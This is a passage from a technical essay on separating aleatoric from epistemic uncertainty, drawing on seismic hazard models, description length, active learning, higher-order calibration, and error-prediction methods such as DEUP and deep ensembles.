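In earthquake engineering, this choice affects how strong a structure has to be. A dam's designers need to know how often shaking at the site will exceed a given level. They combine the rate of earthquakes on each nearby fault with a *ground-motion model*, which predicts shaking from the earthquake's magnitude, its distance and the type of ground. Real shaking scatters widely around the prediction. The usual measure of this scatter is σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the shaking.

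Few sites have enough records to estimate σ from their own data, so modelers pool records from many sites and treat differences between sites as if they were differences between successive earthquakes at one site. *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis without the Ergodic Assumption* (Anderson and Brune, 1999) calls this the *ergodic assumption*. It fails if part of the scatter repeats at the same site. For example, a site on soft sediment that shook more than predicted in the last earthquake will probably do so again in the next.

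Anderson and Brune's later paper, *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, uses a thought experiment to show why the distinction matters. A fault repeatedly produces the same earthquake, with identical shaking at a nearby site each time, but nobody knows how strong the shaking is until the first earthquake. Suppose the pooled model gives a 10% chance that an earthquake will exceed some level of shaking. If the scatter is independent noise in each earthquake, the chance that at least one of ten exceeds the level is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the shaking repeats, the chance is 10%, because either all ten exceed the level or none do. The expected number of exceedances is one in both cases.

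The required strength differs too. With a central prediction of 0.36 g (g is the acceleration of gravity) and a σ of 0.43, the level with a 10% chance of being exceeded in ten earthquakes is 0.97 g if the scatter is noise and 0.62 g if it repeats from one earthquake to the next.

Some rocks in the Mojave Desert led Anderson and Brune to suspect that much of the scatter does repeat. One stands about 15 km from the San Andreas fault, and they estimate that shaking of little more than 0.4 g would topple it. Such rocks have stood for about 10,000 years and must have survived many large earthquakes, yet official maps gave shaking of 1.2 to 1.6 g near faults for a period of about 2,500 years. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive because, as Anderson and Brune acknowledge, the estimates of toppling strength may be wrong or the average prediction may be too high.

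Modelers can drop the ergodic assumption by giving each site its own term. In the notation of Lavrentiadis, Abrahamson and colleagues (2021), in *Overview and Introduction to Development of Non-Ergodic Earthquake Ground-Motion Models*, the old equation is

log shaking = prediction + earthquake term + remainder,

and the new one splits the remainder into a site term, which stays the same in every earthquake, and a smaller remainder. The site term used to be part of the aleatory scatter. Now it is an unknown constant, and its uncertainty is epistemic until recordings at the site pin it down. Fully non-ergodic models do the same for the path that the waves take and for the region where the earthquake starts.

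Engineers handle the epistemic part with a *logic tree*, which Zanetti (2023) describes in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. Each fork is a modeling choice, such as which equation to use or what value to give a parameter, and experts assign a probability to every option. A complete path through the tree is a full model, or theory, and its weight is the product of the probabilities along the path. The *mean hazard* is the weighted average of the paths' rates, just as the posterior predictive is an average over theories. To reclassify site effects from aleatory to epistemic, an analyst adds branches with different values of the site term and uses a smaller σ in each.

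Walling and Abrahamson (2012), in *Non-Ergodic Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*, did this for an imaginary site with four faults, using statistics from earthquakes in Taiwan. Reclassifying the site, path and source effects as epistemic reduced the aleatoric σ from 0.73 to 0.43, which removed about two-thirds of the aleatoric variance. They then computed the hazard for 500 possible versions of these effects. With the ergodic assumption, the 90th-percentile estimate of how often shaking would exceed 0.4 g was 1.4 times the 10th-percentile estimate. Without the assumption, the ratio was 19.9 with no recordings from the site and 6.6 with some recordings. The mean hazard stayed about the same.

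Replacing the imaginary recordings with real ones also changes the prediction for the site, so the extra work matters even to an analyst who looks only at the mean. *Use of Non-Ergodic Ground-Motion Models for the National Hazard Maps* (Abrahamson, Al Atik and Bozorgnia, 2020) reports that in trials for California, σ fell by about 40% and the shaking expected once in 2,500 years rose or fell by as much as a factor of two, depending on the place. Estimates of rare shaking are especially sensitive to σ. As *A Non-ergodic Effective Amplitude Ground-Motion Model for California* (2021) explains, σ controls the slope of the hazard curve, which is how fast the computed rate drops as the shaking gets stronger.

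Liou and Abrahamson (2024) state in *Framework for Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for the Ground‐Motion Characterization* that simple models generally have more aleatory variability and less epistemic uncertainty than complex ones, because most aleatory variability comes from physical effects that the model leaves out.

What counts as noise depends on the task as well as the model. Zhao, Lavrentiadis and Asimaki (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process for Learning Non-Ergodic Ground Motion Model from Physics-Based Simulations*, built a model of the Los Angeles area from more than 200 million simulated records. In a forecast of a future earthquake, how much harder than average the whole earthquake shakes is aleatory. When the task is to fill gaps in the map of an earthquake, they can infer that amount from records at other sites. They class the variation in how the fault slips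 as noise that their approach cannot reduce. But a computer program generated those slip patterns, and anyone with the program and its random seeds could presumably reproduce them.

### Noise as the bits left over

Data compression offers a rule for where to draw the line. Suppose someone transmits a set of data in two parts, first a theory and then whatever the theory leaves open. The length of this *two-part code* is

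total bits = bits for the theory + bits for the data given the theory,

where the second term is −log₂ P(data | theory). The *minimum description length* principle is to choose the theory with the smallest total. The first part then holds the pattern in the data and the second part holds the noise.

This amounts to using Bayes' rule with a prior that halves with each extra bit in the theory, a prior of the kind proposed for Scientist AI. For a theory of L bits, the negative base-2 logarithm of prior times likelihood is L − log₂ P(data | theory), plus a constant. The theory with the shortest total length therefore has the highest posterior probability.

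A regularity goes into the theory only if it saves more bits than it takes to state. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a code that uses the bias needs 0.971 bits per toss on average, compared with one bit for a code that treats the coin as fair. If stating the bias takes ten extra bits, including it shortens the total description only after about 345 tosses. In a shorter record, the extra heads count as noise. The language used to write the theory also matters, but less as the data grow, because switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits.

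*Pseudorandom* sequences show how much the line between structure and noise also depends on the observer. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random *seed* into a long sequence that looks random. One widely used generator encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Suppose a program of 5,000 bits turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The sequence takes slightly more than a million bits to describe as tosses of a fair coin, and nearly all of those bits are noise. Giving the program and its seed instead describes the sequence in 5,256 bits, with no noise.

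Anyone with the seed can predict the whole sequence. A Bayesian with unlimited computing power who knew the program but not the seed would have 2²⁵⁶ hypotheses, each of which determines every bit. All the uncertainty would be epistemic, and a little more than 256 bits of output would normally be enough to identify the seed. A real computer cannot search 2²⁵⁶ seeds, so its user can predict the next bit no better than chance, however long the record.

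In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) build this limit into their definitions. They look for the shortest two-part code among programs that finish within a time limit. The length of the program in that code is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The expected number of bits left over is the *time-bounded entropy*. They prove that a secure generator's output has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy for any observer whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length. Its ordinary entropy is only the length of the seed. Its epiplexity is close to a small constant, because such an observer can find almost nothing in it to learn. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

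For real data, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity and time-bounded entropy by training neural networks. A network's prediction loss falls during training and then levels off. The area between the loss curve and its final level roughly measures epiplexity, and the final loss reflects the noise. Epiplexity measures what an observer can learn, so despite its name it differs from epistemic uncertainty, which is what the observer still doesn't know. Time-bounded entropy is closer to a relativist definition of aleatoric uncertainty in which the modeler must also specify the computing budget.

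### Chance that nobody could remove

Quantum physics seems to provide a counterexample. A radioactive atom has a 50% chance of decaying within its half-life, and on the standard interpretation no earlier measurement would improve that forecast. The uncertainty would then be aleatoric whichever variables a model used. Some interpretations are deterministic. In David Bohm's, exact particle positions fix the outcome, but the theory also implies that nobody can know those positions well enough to make a better forecast than the quantum probabilities.

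Measurement has limits in classical physics too. Collisions between gas molecules magnify small errors so quickly that predicting a molecule's path through a few dozen collisions would require accounting for the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the visible universe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the uncertainty in a coin toss irreducible, except for Laplace's demon, an imaginary being who knows the state of every particle. If no such being is physically possible, the exception hardly weakens their claim.

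A relativist can concede all this and still be right about most of what forecasters call noise. The concession applies to uncertainty that remains for every possible observer, but forecasters usually call something noise because nobody has recorded the relevant variable. Abrahamson (2018) told engineers in *Major Changes to PSHA and SPRA Practice* that most of the σ in traditional ground-motion models came from systematic rather than random effects.

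Anderson and Brune drew the opposite lesson from the earthquake case. They wanted an absolute standard: only what changes from one earthquake to the next at the same site is aleatory, and whatever repeats is epistemic, even if nobody knows its value yet. This standard suits a dam designer, because the dam will stay in one place through many earthquakes. But it still depends on how the earthquake is described. A seismologist who could measure the stress along the fault might predict some of the changes that Anderson and Brune assign to chance.

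Once the model is fixed, however, the split is not arbitrary. The numbers in the lamp table follow from the variables, the rules and their weights, so two analysts who agree on those must agree on the split. In the National Academies report, the US panel called the distinction ambiguous but granted that a fixed class of models gives it "some stability". It also asked analysts to justify their choice of class, since equally valid alternatives could lead to different decisions.

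Evidence can help with that justification. If the differences between sites were pure noise, a site that shook harder than predicted in one earthquake would be no more likely than any other to do so in the next. In the Taiwanese data that Walling and Abrahamson used, which cover 84 sites with records of at least 20 earthquakes each, the differences persist. A modeler may still leave the site out of the model and call these differences noise, but the forecasts for any particular site will be worse than they need to be.

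## The reducibility view: what further data would remove

On the reducibility view, epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is the part that would remain. Kendall and Gal described epistemic uncertainty this way in 2017, and many researchers followed them. The definition appeals to practitioners, who often want to know whether more data is worth collecting. But "more data" is ambiguous. In the example of the lamp with two switches, more records of the near switch would never improve the forecast, while records of the far switch would soon make it perfect.

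### Uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action

Bickford Smith and colleagues work out a precise version in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They start from a decision. Someone has to choose an action a without knowing z, and a loss ℓ(a, z) measures how badly each action turns out. Given a forecast p of z, the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss. The uncertainty of the forecast is that lowest expected loss:

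h[p] = minimum over a of E[ℓ(a, z)].

For a 0.6 forecast of rain, squared error gives the variance and the logarithmic penalty gives the entropy, as before. If the action is to guess "rain" or "dry", with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess, the best guess is "rain" and the uncertainty is 0.4.

New data change the forecast. The reduction in uncertainty is h before the data minus h afterwards, and it can be negative. For example, after the stranger's coin has landed heads ten times in a row, the entropy of the next toss is only about 0.01 bits, but a tail would raise the entropy of the following toss to one bit.

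Since nobody knows in advance what the data will be, Bickford Smith and colleagues average over the data that the real process might produce. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing what to observe, and pₙ is the forecast after n observations. The *expected uncertainty reduction* from m more observations is

EUR(π, m) = E[h[pₙ] − h[pₙ₊ₘ]].

Letting m grow without limit splits the total:

h[pₙ] = EUR(π, ∞) + E[h[p∞]],

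where the first term is reducible and the second is irreducible.

Unlike the Bayesian split, which requires weighted theories and exact updating, this split requires only a loss, a policy and any method that turns data into forecasts, so it also applies to a single neural network. It also depends on the method's defects. If a network would not learn some pattern from any amount of data, the resulting uncertainty is irreducible for that network, even if a better one would learn the pattern quickly.

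### More data from where?

Young uses a simple construction to show that how much uncertainty further data removes can depend heavily on the policy for collecting it. In a version with coins, a learner must forecast a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, but all the training data are tosses of a separate, fair coin. Even a million tosses of the fair coin leave one bit of uncertainty about the trick coin, which a single toss of the trick coin would remove.

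Mutual information counts this bit as epistemic, but under the usual definition it isn't, because more training data never reduces it. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the field's standard measure and its standard definition. A defender might reply that "reducible" means reducible by some data from any source. That reading removes the conflict by making the definition equivalent to the Bayesian measure, but the definition then no longer indicates whether a larger training set would help. Young prefers to divide epistemic uncertainty into the part that more of the same data would remove and the part that only data from a different source would remove.

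In practice, the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is gradual. If one training toss in a thousand comes from the trick coin, more tosses will eventually remove the uncertainty, but after 100 tosses there is still a 90% chance that the learner has learned nothing about that coin.

Bickford Smith and colleagues put the policy into their definition for this reason. They say that a Bayesian learner whose theories include the true one, and who updates exactly, will reach the same final forecast under any policy whose data densely cover the possible inputs. If the learner makes a false assumption or an error in updating, the forecast again depends on the policy. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) likewise defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty experiments could reduce, and concludes that the split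 between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the available apparatus. The reducibility view therefore makes the split relative to the sources of data, much as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen make it relative to the model.

### What mutual information estimates

Nobody has infinite data, so the reducible part has to be estimated. The usual estimate is mutual information, which active-learning researchers call the *BALD score* (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). Bickford Smith and colleagues justify this estimate for cases where the data would eventually single out one theory. They prove that the average entropy within the theories is then the forecaster's best guess (the one with the lowest expected squared error) at the entropy that would remain after infinite data. But the guess depends on the forecaster's current beliefs, which may be poor.

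Suppose a learner considers every chance of heads equally likely, and the coin is in fact fair. If the first toss lands heads, the learner's forecast of heads rises to 2/3, which has an entropy of 0.918 bits. The average entropy across the possible chances of heads, weighted by the learner's updated beliefs, is 0.721 bits. The BALD score is the difference, 0.197 bits. With enough tosses, the forecast will return to 50%, which has an entropy of one bit. The long-run reduction in entropy is therefore −0.082 bits, so the BALD score has the wrong sign as an estimate of it.

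Bickford Smith and colleagues ran experiments of this kind with a fair coin and with normally distributed numbers, because in these cases exact Bayesian updating is easy and the learner is sure to converge to the truth. They used 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations and averaged the errors over 50 repetitions. With few observations, the BALD score could be far from the long-run reduction, and the error shrank as the data grew. The error arose because the learner had too little data to simulate future data well, and neither a false model nor a bad approximation can explain it.

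The score came closer to a smaller quantity, how much the learner would learn about the theories from one more real observation. In the coin example that quantity is 0.123 bits. The score differs from it by 0.074 bits, and from the long-run reduction by 0.279 bits.

This difference may explain why choosing data by the BALD score produced better predictions in the group's larger experiments, even though total entropy tended to be a better estimate of the long-run reduction. An active learner chooses only the next few observations, so what it can learn from them matters more than what it would know after infinitely many. Bickford Smith and colleagues don't claim that this holds everywhere. They note that the BALD score rewards learning about any part of the model, even parts that don't affect the predictions of interest, and that scores aimed at those predictions can work better.

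They advise paying less attention to the infinite-data split and estimating how much a realistic amount of new data would reduce uncertainty. This also requires a model to simulate the data, and the simulation is likely to get worse the further ahead it runs. They would also drop the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic". Alamri and colleagues quote a 2026 reply by Sale and colleagues, who blame the alleged failures on "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks" and want to keep the distinction. The coin example is compatible with that reply, since it discredits one estimate of the reducible part but not the distinction itself.

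### Ignorance as missing data

Simulated data can also be used to define ignorance. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) argues that statisticians are uncertain about a quantity only because some observations are missing. Anyone who had seen every toss of a coin tossed endlessly would know its chance of heads, so uncertainty about that chance is uncertainty about the missing tosses.

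Their procedure, *predictive resampling*, begins with a forecast of the next observation. The statistician draws an imaginary observation from the forecast, adds it to the data as if it were real, updates the forecast and repeats until the estimate settles. Each run produces one value, and the spread of these values over many runs is the statistician's uncertainty.

For the coin that landed heads once, the forecast of heads is 2/3. An imagined head would raise it to 3/4 and an imagined tail would lower it to 1/2. The average of these is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, so each imagined flip changes the forecast but leaves it the same on average. A sequence with this property is a *martingale*. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, for a Bayesian, the forecasts in such runs settle on values whose distribution is exactly the posterior. Fong and colleagues illustrate this with ten observations from a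 bell curve with a variance of 1. The posterior for the curve's mean is centred on 1.84 and has a variance of 1/11. They repeatedly extended the original ten observations with 1,000 imagined ones, and the final estimates of the mean followed almost the same distribution.

The procedure requires no prior or list of theories, and it works with any forecasting rule whose runs settle, including a neural network. *TabMGP* (2025) applies it to TabPFN, a large pretrained network that makes predictions from tables of data. TabPFN's forecasts are not strictly a martingale, but the uncertainty estimates often matched or beat those of ordinary Bayesian methods. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) adapts the procedure to predictions for a single input.

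If the rule that generates the imagined data is overconfident, the runs will vary too little and the statistician will underestimate their ignorance. Wang, Fong and Frazier (2026) show in *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* that the resulting intervals can miss the true value too often unless the user tunes the rule carefully. They suggest starting each run from a random resample of the real data, which requires no extra simulation and makes the intervals err towards being too wide.

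### Predicting several answers at once

Predicting several outcomes together can also reveal ignorance, without a long simulation. As with the two coins at the start, forecasters who agree about one outcome may disagree about several together. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows why this matters with a service that recommends two films to a new viewer. The viewer belongs to one of two equally likely types, and the service wants the viewer to enjoy at least one of the films.

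| Chance of enjoying | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Type B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Unknown type | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Films 3 and 4 are the best choices individually, but a viewer of either type has about a 13% chance of disliking both. Films 1 and 2 make a better pair because one of them will almost certainly please the viewer. Separate forecasts for each film cannot reveal this, even if every forecast is correct.

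Wen and colleagues therefore score a system on its *joint prediction*. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the system gave to a whole list of outcomes. Under some technical conditions, as the list gets longer, the system's excess penalty approaches the error in its posterior over theories. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) applies such scores to popular deep learning methods. Methods that scored similarly on single predictions differed clearly on joint predictions of ten labels.

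*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns joint prediction into a training method. The method uses two independent answers to each question, for instance from two human experts. A network learns to predict the first answer, and then to predict the second given the first. The paper calls this use of the first answer "cheating". Cheating doesn't help a network that has already learned how often experts give each answer, so if seeing the first answer changes its prediction of the second, the network still had something to learn.

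Let p(y) be the predicted probability of answer y, and p(y | y) the predicted probability that the second answer is y when the first one was. The epistemic variance is

V(y) = p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)].

Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half 30%, and the network cannot tell them apart. It should give the first toss a 0.6 probability of heads. After a head, the coin is more likely to be of the 90% kind, so the forecast for a second toss of the same coin rises to 0.75. The formula gives 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.6) = 0.09, which is the variance of the coins' true chances of heads. The variance between the theories in the rain example was also 0.09 because the probabilities were the same.

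Johnson and colleagues prove that this works in general. A network that is calibrated on pairs of answers is also *second-order calibrated*, which means that among inputs the network treats alike, its forecast equals the average of the true probabilities and its epistemic variance equals the variance of those probabilities. The proof makes no assumption about how the answers arise, whereas a Bayesian method can be confidently wrong if none of its theories is true.

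They tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The networks had to predict what share of people would choose each label. They also made a harder version of the test by adding extra classes and scrambling the middle of each picture.

| | Estimated variance | Actual squared error | Estimated variance (harder) | Actual squared error (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
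| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Better of two pair-trained networks | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its estimated variance stayed the same. The pair-trained network's estimate rose with its error. Both methods had two labels per training image, but the ensemble treated them as separate examples.

Another experiment used a small language model that answered requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". Its training data contained only true statements, worded in various ways, so a low probability might mean either that a statement was false or that it was worded unusually. The ratio p(y) / p(y | y) separates these cases. If the model is calibrated on pairs, the average chance of an answer that the experts would never give is at most one minus the average ratio. The measured rate of false answers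 was usually slightly below this bound. For a few malformed answers, however, the ratio was around 10,000 when it should be at most 1, because the model was not calibrated on such text. The guarantee is therefore weakest on strange outputs, where a user would probably want it most.

### Checking the split with repeated labels

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) addresses how to check whether a system has divided its uncertainty correctly. In an example from the paper, a system gives a 50% probability that the bone in an X-ray needs a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, with half of all doctors recommending a cast. Or every doctor might see the answer at once, but the system can't distinguish the scans that clearly need a cast from those that clearly don't.

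With one doctor's opinion per scan, half of the recorded opinions are yes and half are no, whether the scans are ambiguous or clear. A system that cannot tell the scans apart and never sees the same one twice could not distinguish these cases with any amount of such data. A second independent opinion on each scan would reveal the difference, because the doctors would disagree about half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

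This leads to a definition. A system that outputs a second-order distribution is *higher-order calibrated* if the following holds for every group of inputs that receive the same output: the distribution that the system states matches the actual distribution of true probabilities in the group. If it states "half at 0% and half at 100%", then half the scans in the group must be clear negatives and half clear positives. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that, for such a system,

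- the aleatoric estimate equals the average true noise in the group, and
- the epistemic estimate equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true probabilities from the group's average.

The theorem assumes nothing about the process behind the data. It also defines epistemic uncertainty concretely, as the real differences between cases that the system treats as the same. But the guarantee is for the average over a group, so the estimate may be wrong for any single scan.

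The amount of data required depends on the measure. For variance, two labels per input are enough. If the true probability of a positive label is p, two labels disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one label. Half the rate of disagreement in a group is therefore its average noise, and the rest of the total variance is epistemic. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) also uses this form of the split. The two labels disagree on 50% of the ambiguous scans, so the noise there is 0.25, which is the whole variance of a 50% forecast. The noise is zero for the clear scans because their labels never disagree.

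Estimating entropy or the full distribution of true probabilities takes more labels. For a system that is perfectly calibrated on sets of k labels, Ahdritz and colleagues bound the remaining error by the number of classes divided by 2√k. Bringing this bound down to 0.1 for a yes-or-no question takes 100 labels per input. Their method also requires many inputs per group. By their formula, an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 1,000 inputs per group with two labels and two classes, and about 13 million with ten labels and ten classes.

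These are worst-case guarantees, and the method can be useful with less. They tested it on the photographs that Johnson and colleagues used, dividing the images into 100 groups and calibrating an ordinary classifier on half of the 10,000 images. Its aleatoric estimates became more accurate with more labels per image, with a clear gain beyond two. The images with the most epistemic uncertainty relative to noise were mostly odd angles and close crops that people recognised easily. Those with the least were mostly blurry or ambiguous pictures on which people disagreed.

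When each case has only a few labels, the observed shares can vary more than the true probabilities. Two tosses of a fair coin show 0%, 50% or 100% heads, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. Anyone who took these shares for the true probabilities would conclude that fair coins differ widely. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) measures this effect on artificial tasks with known probabilities. In a credit-risk task with two labels per case, the fitted system's error was 0.017 against the expected pattern of label pairs, but 0.144 against the distribution of true probabilities.

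*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a test that needs only one label per input. Among inputs that receive the same second-order distribution, the observed label frequency should equal that distribution's mean. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, but it doesn't check the distribution's spread, so a system that mistook every fair coin for a trick coin and vice versa would pass.

Many important questions have no second label. If 300 of the hospital's thousand patients react to the new drug, the records cannot show whether every patient had a 30% chance of reacting or 300 were certain to react and the other 700 were certain not to. Treating the same patients again might show which is true, if the first dose did not change how they respond to the second.

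## The error view: how far the predictor may be from the truth

The guarantee that Ahdritz and colleagues proved compares a system's forecasts with the true probabilities. On the error view, this comparison defines epistemic uncertainty. A predictor's *risk* on an input is its expected loss under the true probabilities. Even a predictor that knows those probabilities has some risk, the *Bayes risk*, and that is the aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic uncertainty is the *excess risk*:

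excess risk = risk of the predictor − Bayes risk.

If tomorrow's temperature has a true mean of 22 degrees and a variance of 1, a forecast of 18 has an expected squared error of 1 + (18 − 22)² = 17. The best forecast, 22, has an expected squared error of 1, so the excess risk is 16. Under the logarithmic penalty, the excess risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true probabilities from the forecast. Alamri and colleagues trace this reading of the divergence to Kull and Flach (2015).

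The Bayesian view measures epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, which averages a forecast's extra loss, in bits, across the theories and gave 0.296 in the rain example. On the error view, epistemic uncertainty is the extra loss under the true theory alone, called the excess risk, but the forecaster doesn't know which theory is true. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats mutual information as a fallible estimate of the excess risk.

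The estimate also depends on how the system makes its forecast. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) derives many existing measures by substituting theories drawn from the posterior for the truth, the predictor or both. If a system picks theory A or B at random and forecasts from that theory alone, its expected excess risk is 0.659 bits, more than twice that of the averaged forecast.

The best possible predictor must use the same inputs as the predictor being evaluated. The observer who records only the near switch of the hallway lamp forecasts 50%, which is the best forecast possible from that switch, so the excess risk is zero. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov et al., 2026) makes this condition explicit and applies it to questions such as "Who won the race?" If the user could mean several races, even the best predictor must spread its probability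 over several winners. Asking the user which race they mean would reduce this uncertainty, but improving the model would not. The paper calls the part of the Bayes risk that such a clarification would remove *specification uncertainty*.

### Training a second model to predict errors

If five networks all forecast 18 degrees when the true mean is 22, they don't disagree, so the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is zero. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two causes of such errors. The learner may lack the data or computing time to find the best predictor in its model class, or even that predictor may be wrong. The spread of a posterior reflects only the first cause. The paper proposes counting both as epistemic uncertainty, because a neural network can often correct a systematic error if it gets more examples of the cases it handles badly.

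Their method, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), learns from the errors themselves:

1. Train the main predictor.
2. Run it on examples held out of training, and record the loss on each.
3. Train a second model to predict that loss from the input.
4. Subtract an estimate of the noise.

In the temperature example, the recorded losses on similar days would average about 17, and subtracting a noise variance of 1 would leave 16.

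Step 4 is difficult because the user cannot tell from a single error how much of it is noise. If the process is noiseless, there is nothing to subtract. If an experimenter can repeat each measurement, half the squared difference between two results equals the noise variance on average. Otherwise the user can leave the noise in and treat the predicted loss as an upper bound. The predicted loss still ranks inputs correctly if the noise is about the same for all of them.

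A learner that chooses its own data can rarely set data aside for testing, so DEUP tests the current predictor on each new example and records the error before adding the example to the training data. These errors become outdated as the predictor improves. To compensate, the model that learns to predict them also receives information about the current training data, such as their density near the input.

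Lahlou and colleagues tested DEUP on a classifier for small photographs of animals and vehicles. To generate training data on unfamiliar inputs for the second model, they trained versions of the classifier on eight of the ten classes and recorded the losses on the other two. They then ran the full classifier on pictures of house numbers. DEUP's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the actual losses, compared with 0.38 for a deep ensemble and 0.29 for Monte Carlo dropout. When the second model received only the image, without the facts about the training data, the correlation was about 0.36.

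Another test of DEUP was to predict how well pairs of cancer drugs work together. Intervals that should have contained 68% of the results contained 36% with DEUP and 11% with an ensemble of three networks. The comparison favours DEUP, because its estimate still included measurement noise and the ensemble's disagreement did not. Even so, DEUP's intervals were much too narrow.

When outcomes are noisy, the second model needs more data, and subtracting one estimate from another can give a negative uncertainty, as it did in one of the paper's examples. The second model can also be wrong about inputs unlike those whose errors it was trained on, so it may fail on the same inputs as the main predictor.

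### Noise, bias and variance

A predictor's error depends partly on luck: which examples were in the training set, and which random numbers set the network's starting weights. Averaging over both gives a standard result for squared error:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance.

The *bias* is the difference between the true mean and the average forecast of all the predictors that training might have produced. The *variance* measures how widely those predictors scatter around their average. By the law of total variance, it is the sum of a *procedural* part and a *data* part. The procedural part is the scatter among networks trained on the same data, and the data part is how much the average forecast of such networks varies from one training set to another.

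Suppose the true mean is again 22 degrees with a noise variance of 1, and there are two equally likely training sets and two equally likely random starts:

| Forecast | Start 1 | Start 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set 1 | 17 | 19 | 18 |
| Training set 2 | 21 | 23 | 22 |

The overall average is 20, so the squared bias is 4. Each forecast is 1 degree from the average for its training set, which makes the procedural variance 1. Each training set's average is 2 degrees from 20, which makes the data variance 4. The expected squared error is 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 10.

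A deep ensemble trained on the first set produces only the forecasts 17 and 19. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is 1, but its average forecast of 18 has an excess risk of 16.

### When error looks like noise

*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues from this decomposition that the popular ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty are "fundamentally incomplete". These methods, such as ensembles, dropout and Bayesian neural networks, produce a second-order distribution, which measures how far a system's theories lie from one another. Bias is the distance from the truth, and the system does not have the truth to compare against, so the paper concludes that no such method can detect its own bias.

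Bias can arise because no network of a given design matches the truth, or because training does not find the network that does. Jiménez and colleagues think the second cause matters more in deep learning, since large networks can approximate almost any function. They attribute this failure to limited data and to regularization, which refers to techniques that stop a network from fitting every quirk of its training data. Regularization makes networks agree more but also increases bias, so a low epistemic estimate may be a product of the training method.

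The missing error can reappear as noise, because a network learns its noise variance from its own squared errors. On average,

learned noise = true noise + (true mean − forecast)².

For the forecast of 18 degrees, the network would report a noise variance of 17 when the true value is 1.

Jiménez and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional problem. The outcome is sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) plus noise with variance x⁴, for x between 0 and 1. Between 0 and 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven full waves with almost no noise. Above 0.4, it slopes gently, but the noise variance rises to 1. A good method should therefore report mostly epistemic uncertainty below 0.4 and mostly aleatoric uncertainty above it.

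On the left, a deep ensemble of ten networks did the reverse. The networks failed to learn the waves in similar ways, so their forecasts differed little and the epistemic estimate was low. They counted the gap between their forecasts and the data as noise, so the aleatoric estimate was far too high. Increasing the training set from 50 to 500 examples made the forecasts more alike, but the networks still counted their error on the left as noise.

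Jiménez and colleagues measured the variance that the ensemble missed by training 200 networks, using ten random starts on each of 20 fresh data sets. With 100 examples per data set, the variance across all the networks averaged 0.041, while the ensemble's epistemic estimate averaged 0.007. The ensemble's forecasts differed from the true curve by 0.147 on average, so the mean squared bias was at least 0.02, about three times the epistemic estimate.

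They repeated the exercise with 1.2 million New York taxi trips, divided into 100 separate training sets, and trained five networks on each set to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration. The variance averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural and 0.0033 came from the choice of training set. A deep ensemble's estimate was 0.0083, fairly close to the procedural part. Giving each network in the ensemble its own random sample of the data should have added some of the variance from the choice of training set, but the estimate was almost the same, at 0.0082.

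The experiments show that the error can be large even on a simple problem, but "fundamentally" is too strong. A Bayesian who gave enough prior weight to rapidly oscillating curves would be unsure what the curve did between the data points, and the spread of the posterior would reflect the likely error. The ensemble failed because it contained no such curves.

Treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds, as Jiménez and colleagues advise, is not always safe. In their own results with 100 examples, the Laplace approximation gave an epistemic variance of 4.2, about a hundred times the variance across the 200 networks. Their advice to check for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, is sounder. DEUP automates the check with held-out data.

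### Lucky guesses and posterior risk

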